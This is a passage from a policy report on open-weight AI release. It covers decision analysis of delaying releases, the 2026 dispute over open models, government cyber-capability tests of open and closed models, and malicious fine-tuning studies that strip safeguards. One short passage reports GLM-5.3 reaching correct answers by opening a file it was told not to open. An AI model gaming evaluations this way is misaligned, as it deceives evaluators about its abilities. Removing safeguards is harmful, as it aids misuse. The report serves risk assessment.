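| A test identifies every dangerous model | 8 |
| A test catches three out of four dangerous models | 3.5 |
| A test catches half of them | 0 |
| A test reveals nothing | 0 |
| A test reveals nothing, but defenders reduce the possible loss to 40 | 2 |
| A rival is certain to publish an equivalent model in the second period | −10 |
| A rival has an even chance of doing so | −1 |
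| A rival waits for the same test and acts on the result | 8 |

After an uninformative test, the chance of danger is still 20%. Releasing in the second period would be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the government should refuse, and it has gained nothing by waiting. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. A test that catches half of the dangerous models is no better, even though it provides some information. A model that passes still has a one in nine chance of being dangerous, which makes the expected loss (11.1) larger than the benefit (10). Waiting can still have value without any learning if defenders use the time well, as the fifth row shows.

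Waiting is the worse choice if a rival will publish in the second period whatever the test finds, because the government gives up the first period's benefits and the danger arrives anyway. If the rival might not publish, waiting is better as long as the chance that it will is below 44%. An American official would therefore have to forecast what Chinese developers and their government will do, which is hard. President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source in July 2026, but he asked for "security and controllability" in the same speech, and Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. Waiting recovers its full value if the rival acts on the same test, which is a strong argument for agreeing on tests with other countries.

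The example also shows how people can agree on a decision without agreeing on probabilities. With a decisive test and no rival, waiting is the best choice whenever the chance of danger is above 11%, so someone who puts it at 15% and someone who puts it at 80% can both support the delay. A government unwilling to name any figure can compare the worst-case regret of each choice, which is the most the result could fall short of the best possible in hindsight. That shortfall is 80 for releasing now, 20 for refusing for good, and 10 for waiting.

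Below 11%, the loss from delay exceeds the value of the information, however good the test. At 10%, releasing now is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9. Waiting can also cause damage. In the OECD chapter's example of climate policy, a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it can't recover but allows warming it can't reverse. If an AI model is withheld, attackers may exploit software flaws that defenders would have found with it. Damage of more than 8 would cancel the whole value of waiting in the numerical example.

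Policymakers who prefer caution still need to estimate these quantities. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

### The dispute of July 2026

These questions became a public dispute after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers it accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. On 24 July, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, shared an open letter defending open weights, which had 25 signatories (Fortune, 2026). By 2 August it had 235, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

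Google and OpenAI at first abstained and then signed. Anthropic did not sign, and its critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The lobbying continued in December, when the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

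### Open unless strong evidence shows unacceptable risk

The case for openness by default starts from a comparison with other general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the web, which governments do not ration just because someone might misuse them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, would permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that less costly measures cannot reduce. Regulators would have to weigh proven risks against benefits, considering the likelihood and size of the harm and their confidence in the estimate. An estimated 5% chance of disaster deserves more weight if it is based on repeated experiments than if it is a guess.

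The commentary argues that defences outside the model, such as banks that block payments, can also reduce the risk. If governments keep the best models closed instead, every business and public agency will have to rent them from a few companies it cannot inspect, which the commentary calls "digital feudalism". By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

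Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Huang shared, adds that closed models can also fail or be broken into, and that outsiders may not notice. If everyone depends on a few closed models, one failure affects many people. The signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' and that many independent teams will find more weaknesses than one company can. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace. They oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions", and want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

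If policymakers wait for demonstrated harm, the weights will already be public when it appears. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. The letter has no good answer to this, but the commentary has a partial one. It would accept a requirement that developers of the most advanced models obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. Tests could then provide the evidence before anyone is harmed.

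One of the commentary's premises, that even the best models gave criminals only a negligible advantage, is now outdated. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser and had written working attacks without human guidance. This gives regulators specific evidence to weigh against a presumption of openness, at least for hacking, though it does not refute that presumption.

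Many of the letter's signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models. Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks sell access to open models that other companies paid to train, a business that the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes. Google and OpenAI earn money from closed models, so their support is less obviously self-interested, but a promise to oppose "premature" restrictions commits them to very little.

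### Test first, and let the results decide

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals, he argued, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called instead for mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, from any country. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

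This position is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to settle the general argument about openness first. Amodei doubted the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. Software companies can release a fix much faster. A presumption that suits software could therefore be disastrous in biology, and separate tests would show where the danger lies.

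Thinking Machines followed a similar course with Inkling. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. It then compared the results with those of existing open-weight models and published the weights because it judged them unlikely to add material risk. The company's principle is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step.

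Mandatory tests would still favour closed models. A closed developer can point to its monitoring and account bans, while an open developer has to show that its model is acceptable after someone has removed the safeguards. AI Frontiers complained that closed developers' practices had largely shaped the emerging standards. Anthropic sells closed models, and Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he denied that this was the aim. He also wants export controls on chips and measures against distillation, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

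The unequal burden reflects a real difference, since an open developer can't repair a mistake after release. A government can limit the commercial advantage by having an independent body design the tests and by keeping the exemption for weaker models generous.

A harder problem is that neither company has said which results should stop a release. Thinking Machines lists this among its open questions, along with how much weight to give uncertainty. In the worked example, the test has value only because the government refuses a model that fails. A developer who runs tests but releases the model whatever they show gains nothing from them except a warning to others. Amodei also conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need the Chinese government's cooperation. He thought a limited agreement on biological weapons was possible, because China also has an interest in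 preventing them.

### Widen access in stages

Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Most systems could remain open, and existing models need not be withdrawn. If an advanced model exceeded set safety thresholds but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download its weights. Biomedical researchers already work under such rules when they use UK Biobank's health and genetic records. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that gives them no access to the weights. Some models might never become open, and the authors accept that most of the world would then have to do without them.

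Staged release differs from a plain delay because people use the model while the evidence comes in. Thinking Machines describes what each group can contribute:

- Trusted defenders use the hosted model early and repair the weaknesses it finds, as organisations with early access to Mythos did.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it to build tools that detect and block attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings and learn how its safeguards fail.
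- The public uses it under monitoring, which shows what kinds of misuse to expect.

Hosted access makes waiting for the test much more valuable. Suppose it brings benefits of 6 in each period, instead of the 10 from full release, with negligible risk. The government permits hosted access during the test, then full release if the model passes and continued hosting if it fails. This is worth 6 + (80% × 10) + (20% × 6) = 15.2, compared with 8 for waiting without any access. Waiting also remains worthwhile at a higher chance that a rival will publish, up to 79% with hosted access compared with 44% without it. These advantages would largely disappear if hosted access brought almost none of the benefits, as for a hospital that may not send its data elsewhere.

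Theoretical work also supports gradual widening. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, which comes from using a technology more widely, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. Wider use risks irreversible harm, while waiting postpones the benefits. In their model, a company cares too little about the harm it may cause others, and the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned privately. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how far the technology may expand in each period and revising the limit as information arrives. The proof applies less well to the last stage, publishing weights, because it assumes that expansion can proceed in steps, and publication moves at once from controlled access to access for everyone.

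Koh and Sanguanmoo do not argue for halting AI development. They regard the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in large AI experiments as premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and continued development had taught people a great deal. But a good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking. In the worked example, waiting is the better choice even though four out of five immediate releases turn out well.

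Staging has practical weaknesses. A single researcher who leaks the weights turns a restricted release into an open one, so sharing weights with a vetted group is much riskier than hosting the model. Somebody must also do the vetting, and small companies or researchers in poorer countries may find it hard to qualify. Monitored users are likely to behave better than those who later run the model in private, so a trial period without incidents reveals little about how private users will behave. And if "demonstrated safety" means proof that nobody can do serious harm with a model, no capable model will ever pass. Elsewhere in their report, Özcan and colleagues offer a more workable standard that requires credible evidence that people can effectively reduce the risks.

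Hosted access also earns money, so a developer has a reason to stay at that stage longer than safety requires. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning hosted models, which is one of the stages it recommends, but it also says the stages must move fast enough for defenders' lessons to remain useful. The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, proposes a bargain that would limit the delay. Leading AI companies would receive protection from antitrust law so they could cooperate on security, and in return would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations. The evaluations have to take priority over the schedule, because otherwise the arrangement becomes another fixed course.

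### Who has to prove what

The three positions have more in common than it seems. The AI Frontiers commentary accepts outside evaluation before release, Amodei opposes a ban, and *Beyond the Binary* would leave most models open. They differ mainly on what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. The developer publishes under openness by default, but has to wait under a rule of demonstrated safety. Testing models before release settles only the clear cases unless someone also decides who has the burden of proof.

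NTIA wrote that restrictions on access should require "significant evidence of risk". The amount of evidence required should depend on the size of the possible loss. Suppose that no test is available and the government must either permit the release in the worked example or refuse it for good. It should permit the release if the chance of danger is below 20% when the possible loss is 100, or below 2% when the possible loss is 1,000. An estimated 5% chance of danger would therefore justify release in the first case and refusal in the second.

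This reasoning is dangerous because anyone can use it to justify a ban by imagining a large enough disaster. The commentary's insistence on confidence is a useful check on this. Whoever proposes a restriction should have to describe a specific route to the harm, the people who could follow it and the step that the model makes easier. The developer should then have to test that step, since it can do so before anyone else has the model. If the results show serious danger, the burden of proof moves to whoever still wants to publish.

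When test results are inconclusive, the decision should depend on the possible harm. If a model would at worst plausibly cause somewhat more fraud, the government should let the developer publish it, because banks and the police can respond and the public starts to benefit immediately. If the model might help a small group start an epidemic, the developer should keep it on its own servers while testing continues. This restriction is much harder to justify once a model with the same biological capabilities is already public.

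## Capability tests: how far open models trail closed ones

Officials can often predict roughly what an open model will be able to do, because a closed model has usually reached the same capabilities first. NTIA treated closed models as a leading indicator, or early sign, of coming risks, and recommended testing the most advanced ones partly for this reason. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it, also called the capability lag. Restrictions work best during this period, before any open-weight model has the capability.

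Defenders can use the months before open models catch up to find vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic's own researchers, reports that these organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The organisations had about four months before the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, published GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks without human help.

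### From test scores to months

The simplest way to measure the lag is to give an open-weight model and several older closed models the same tasks, find the closed model with the closest score, and count the months between the two release dates.

The measured lag depends on which dates are used. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, for example, is twelve days longer if one counts to the publication of its weights instead of its launch as a service. The developer of a closed model also has the capability before the model's release date. A government that tests closed models before launch therefore has more time to prepare for open models with the same capabilities than one that reads about the closed models afterwards.

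The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, combines many tests into one score. It adapted a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here the students are AI models. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the probability that the model solves the task is

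*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800 on this scale when CAISI tested it in April 2026. Two American closed models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, scored 999 and 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI put the lag at eight months because V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out that much earlier. Using a single score assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models. If a model is excellent at mathematics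 and poor at hacking, its average describes neither skill well.

Both methods measure the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has just matched. They don't show how long today's best closed model will stay ahead, because nobody knows yet when an open model will match it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, instead starts from the release of each leading closed model and measures the time until an open model first equals it. Some closed models were still unmatched at the time of the report, and an average that leaves these out can make the lag look shorter than it will turn out to be.

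### The British study of July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with earlier closed ones.

The first part used 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program or working out how a program operates without its source code. A technically minded person with little knowledge of security could do 18 of them, while 25 needed one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten, and eight needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This held at all four levels of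 difficulty, although eight tasks are few for judging the expert level. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second part used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The institute could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of the long task.

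UK AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking, so V4-Pro trailed the best ones there by more than seven months. UK AISI gave less weight to the simulated networks because it had only a few of them. The evidence that the gap has narrowed is most convincing for the best open-weight model on short tasks.

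### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together and published the results on 23 July, so officials and defenders had at least a few days' warning. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2.

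One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and builds the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, averaged over all the flaws. The early milestones include crashing V8, and the most serious is running any code the attacker chooses.

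*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a cyberattack benchmark, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points between models means little.

The gap is much larger at the final milestone, which requires a model to run its own code. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. An attacker needs this step to take over a computer, though a skilled one might complete Kimi K3's partial attacks by hand. Kimi K3's score of 0 out of 41 also doesn't prove that it can't reach the milestone, because by the usual statistical standard its true success rate could be as high as about 7%.

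On the attack test "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if somebody told it to and gave it initial access.

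One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 0.3% and 45%. If the rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. But against a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the security team. "The Last Ones" has no security team or defensive software, attackers aren't penalized for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure there was a route through it.

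The institutes switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. A criminal using a closed model would face working filters, so for them the practical difference between Kimi K3 and the American models is smaller than the difference in scores. Compared with GLM-5.2, the existing open-weight baseline, Kimi K3 completed six more steps on average and an occasional full attack.

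### Later open models

Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3, published in August 2026, suggested that the model had caught up with Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.3 also scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. It did less well than Western models on other security and coding tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

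Outside testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 had improved, but not that it had caught up with the best closed models. The security research company Irregular gave it thirteen multi-stage attacks to carry out, and it completed three of them at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's government AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). On an index of several hacking tests compiled by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 equalled the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

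Epoch AI also tried the model on real software. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the repair before all users have received it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such repairs to attacks on six recent Firefox releases. For about $1,000 of computing, it could produce a web page that reads the files of anyone who visits it. This limits what defenders can gain from a head start, because repairing a flaw early does not protect people who haven't yet received the update, and the published repair may show attackers where to look.

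In the newest government test, from December 2026, UK AISI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger security, including real-time antivirus software. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) treats Mythos 5, released in June, as representative of the best closed models at that time. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* gives the detailed results. On the first network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once on a harder version, and neither model completed the hardest network.

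There were too few attempts to tell from three successes against two which model is better, and a large difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Still, a match with a June model puts the lag at four to five months. UK AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held since July, while the capabilities available to everyone had risen considerably. The result also partly addresses the objection to "The Last Ones", because the model succeeded despite antivirus software. A security team that investigates alarms and shuts out the intruder would be a further obstacle.

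### Why one model can have several lags

Estimates of the overall lag range from about three months to about a year and a half. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told NTIA that it was about a year and a half. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, put it at four months on one index of standard tests and at up to eight months on a measure of the length of task a model can complete. Mozilla's 2026 report put it at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka's December ranking put it at about three months.

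A single model's lag can vary by test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about two months behind on the tests its developer chose, five on the British hacking tasks, more than seven on the simulated network, and eight on CAISI's combined score. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how such differences arise. Mythos Preview, the closed model in the table, was only two months older than GLM-5.2.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
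|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (SMT 2025) | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on V8 (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The first two tests have become too easy. Once every good model scores above 90%, a better one has hardly any room to stand out. The same thing happened in late 2025 with Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot AI. CAISI found it almost level with GPT-5 on a test of general knowledge, at 89.3% against 89.8%, but far behind on a set of hacking problems, at 40.0% against 73.5%. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring the lag over several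 years with one fixed set of tests, because each test suits only the models of a particular period.

Developers can also prepare for tests they know. According to DeepSeek's figures, V4-Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, and V4-Pro did noticeably worse on the two whose tasks are not public. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, one of the private tests. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to well-known tests at the expense of its general ability. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the gap between public and private tests also appears in CAISI's data.

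Two models that look similar on short tasks can differ greatly on a long attack, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 98.7% of the time will complete about 66% of its attacks, while one that succeeds 93.1% of the time will complete about 10%. These are close to the completion rates of the best closed models and Kimi K3, respectively, on "The Last Ones". The example is simplified, since in real attacks some steps are harder than others and a model can often try again.

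Finally, a lag in months does not show how large the gap in scores is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the best closed model scores 20% in January, 22% in February, 24% in March and 60% in April. An open-weight model that scores 24% in July is four months behind, because it matches the March model, but it is at least 36 points behind the best closed model. Without the jump in April, the best closed model would have reached 32% by July, and a four-month lag would have been a gap of 8 points. The best closed models made a jump of this kind in hacking in the spring of 2026, so a model could soon afterwards be a few months behind and still fail at tasks the best models did routinely.

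For an official worried about a particular harm, the most useful lag is the one on tasks that resemble that harm.

### What the runs cost

A cheaper model lets attackers try more often. UK AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the average costs were:

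- $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2
- $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro

The price of one run with Opus would therefore buy about 71 runs with V4-Pro. The extra runs help an attacker only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, because repeated attempts are useless if it always gets stuck at the same step. The figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, and anyone who runs one privately has to buy or rent the hardware.

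The saving is much smaller compared with a cheap closed model. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven tests. V4-Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. This was still a change from 2025, when CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on both cost and performance.

For a stronger model, the more informative figure is the cost of a successful attack. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each success by Kimi K3.1 Pro on the new simulated networks cost about $42. That price would hardly deter anyone who expects to collect a ransom. UK AISI gave no equivalent figure for Mythos 5, so the test does not show whether the open model was cheaper for the same result.

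### Biology

The hacking results do not carry over to biology, as UK AISI cautioned, and the government tests of open-weight models do not estimate how far they trail closed models on biological weapons. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes sensitive biological questions, but it measures how readily and in how much detail the model answers, not whether the answers are right. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did and fewer than other Chinese models. These results are evidence about GLM-5.2's safeguards, but they are little help in judging what the model could teach someone.

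There is some indirect evidence. GLM-5.2 almost matched Mythos Preview on graduate-level science questions, some of them about biology, though that test no longer distinguishes between good models. On the olympiad questions of a harder test, FrontierScience, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. UK AISI reports that the best models overtook specialists with doctorates on its biology questions in early 2024. Even if open-weight models trailed by a year and a half, they would have reached that level by the autumn of 2025.

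However, making a biological weapon requires delicate laboratory work as well as knowledge, and models may differ much more in how well they guide someone through that work than in how well they answer questions. There is therefore the least evidence about the lag in biological capabilities, which matters most to a government that fears an epidemic more than a wave of hacking. Such a government should commission tests that give open and closed models the same biological tasks, and publish the difference in results even if the tasks have to stay secret.

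### Scores that are too low or too high

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, for example by improving its instructions or giving it suitable tools. UK AISI did little of this for the open-weight models in its July study, and thought it had slightly underestimated them as a result. Elicitation can make a substantial difference. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics problems when CAISI left out the wording that Z.ai recommends. In late 2024, the best tools and instructions from outside developers raised success on a well-known programming test by almost 40% over a basic set-up.

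Better elicitation helps closed models too, so it does not automatically shorten the lag. But anyone can keep improving an open-weight model after its release, including by further training, so its score on release day is better treated as a minimum. This applies especially to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 even though Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its training data.

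Scores can also be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes further tests by Irregular in which the model reached some of its correct answers by cheating. A model that finds the answer to a puzzle in a file it was told not to open has not shown that it can solve the puzzle. But the same willingness to break rules could be useful in a real attack, so testers should read the records of what a model did and report such cases separately from the score.

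### Whether the lag will last

In July 2026, UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the leap that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. The leap might have depended on methods or computing power that other developers lacked. An open-weight model later reached the level of Mythos 5 within five months of Mythos 5's release, and within about seven months of the spring leap. This is one case, and the next advance may be harder or easier to copy.

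According to UK AISI, the lag could change depending on how much computing power and data training requires, how much access developers of open models have to that computing power, and how willing they are to keep publishing their models. If Moonshot and Z.ai kept their best models closed, the lag would grow even if Chinese developers were as capable as before.

Closed developers may also affect the lag through how they guard their services. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report on Chinese models that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, open-weight models follow closely partly because of distillation, and better protection against it would lengthen the lag. A closed model would then start to lose its lead when its developer sells access to it, and a period of restricted access like the one for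 Mythos Preview would delay imitators as well as give defenders time. Officials can't count on these measures to slow open models, because they don't know how much of the progress came from copying, and a developer that has caught up by copying may be able to continue without it.

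## Experiments on misuse: altered models and human trials

The institutes that measured the capability lag mostly tested open-weight models as released. But an attacker can remove a model's safeguards and then train it further for a particular crime, so some experimenters alter models before measuring them. Others run trials in which volunteers attempt a difficult task with or without a model, because a model's high test score doesn't show that a person could use its answers.

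### Why testers alter a model first

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that users have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also accidentally weaken its safeguards and bring out harmful behaviour. The paper concludes that enough training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them burdensome.

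Developers of open models have often estimated the possible harm by counting how many unsafe requests the model refuses, but this can be misleading. On a test that asks for long written answers about the stages of making a biological threat, the release version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers altered the model, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Only the second score measures the model's knowledge, since the first reflects refusals, which an attacker can remove.

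### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The altered version came from an August 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, they wanted to know the most harm it could do. They called their method malicious fine-tuning, a kind of worst-case fine-tuning in which testers train a model further to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained the model as that attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

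The researchers first removed the model's refusals. It then declined almost no unsafe requests, and its general ability did not decline. They next trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking, with 264 security puzzles as practice.

For comparison, they used three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. They used the version of o3 without refusals for biology, but the ordinary version for hacking because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

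On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, but usually by a small margin. It was level with Kimi K2 on one test, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on another, and within the margin of error of all three other open models on a third. Its lead was statistically significant only on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in written procedures. OpenAI ran four more tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. On these, the altered model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

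The extra training helped much less with hacking. The model improved slightly on professional-level puzzles, by less than the margin of error, and stayed behind o3. On five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing. Most of the model's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up too early, and had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but not while trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

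### How OpenAI concluded that the added risk was small

OpenAI relied on comparisons with a fixed standard and with models people could already download. Its safety policy rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, and the altered gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall on OpenAI's own tests. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible, and OpenAI published the weights.

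The researchers gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so the second comparison probably exaggerated its lead over the other open models, which strengthens the conclusion.

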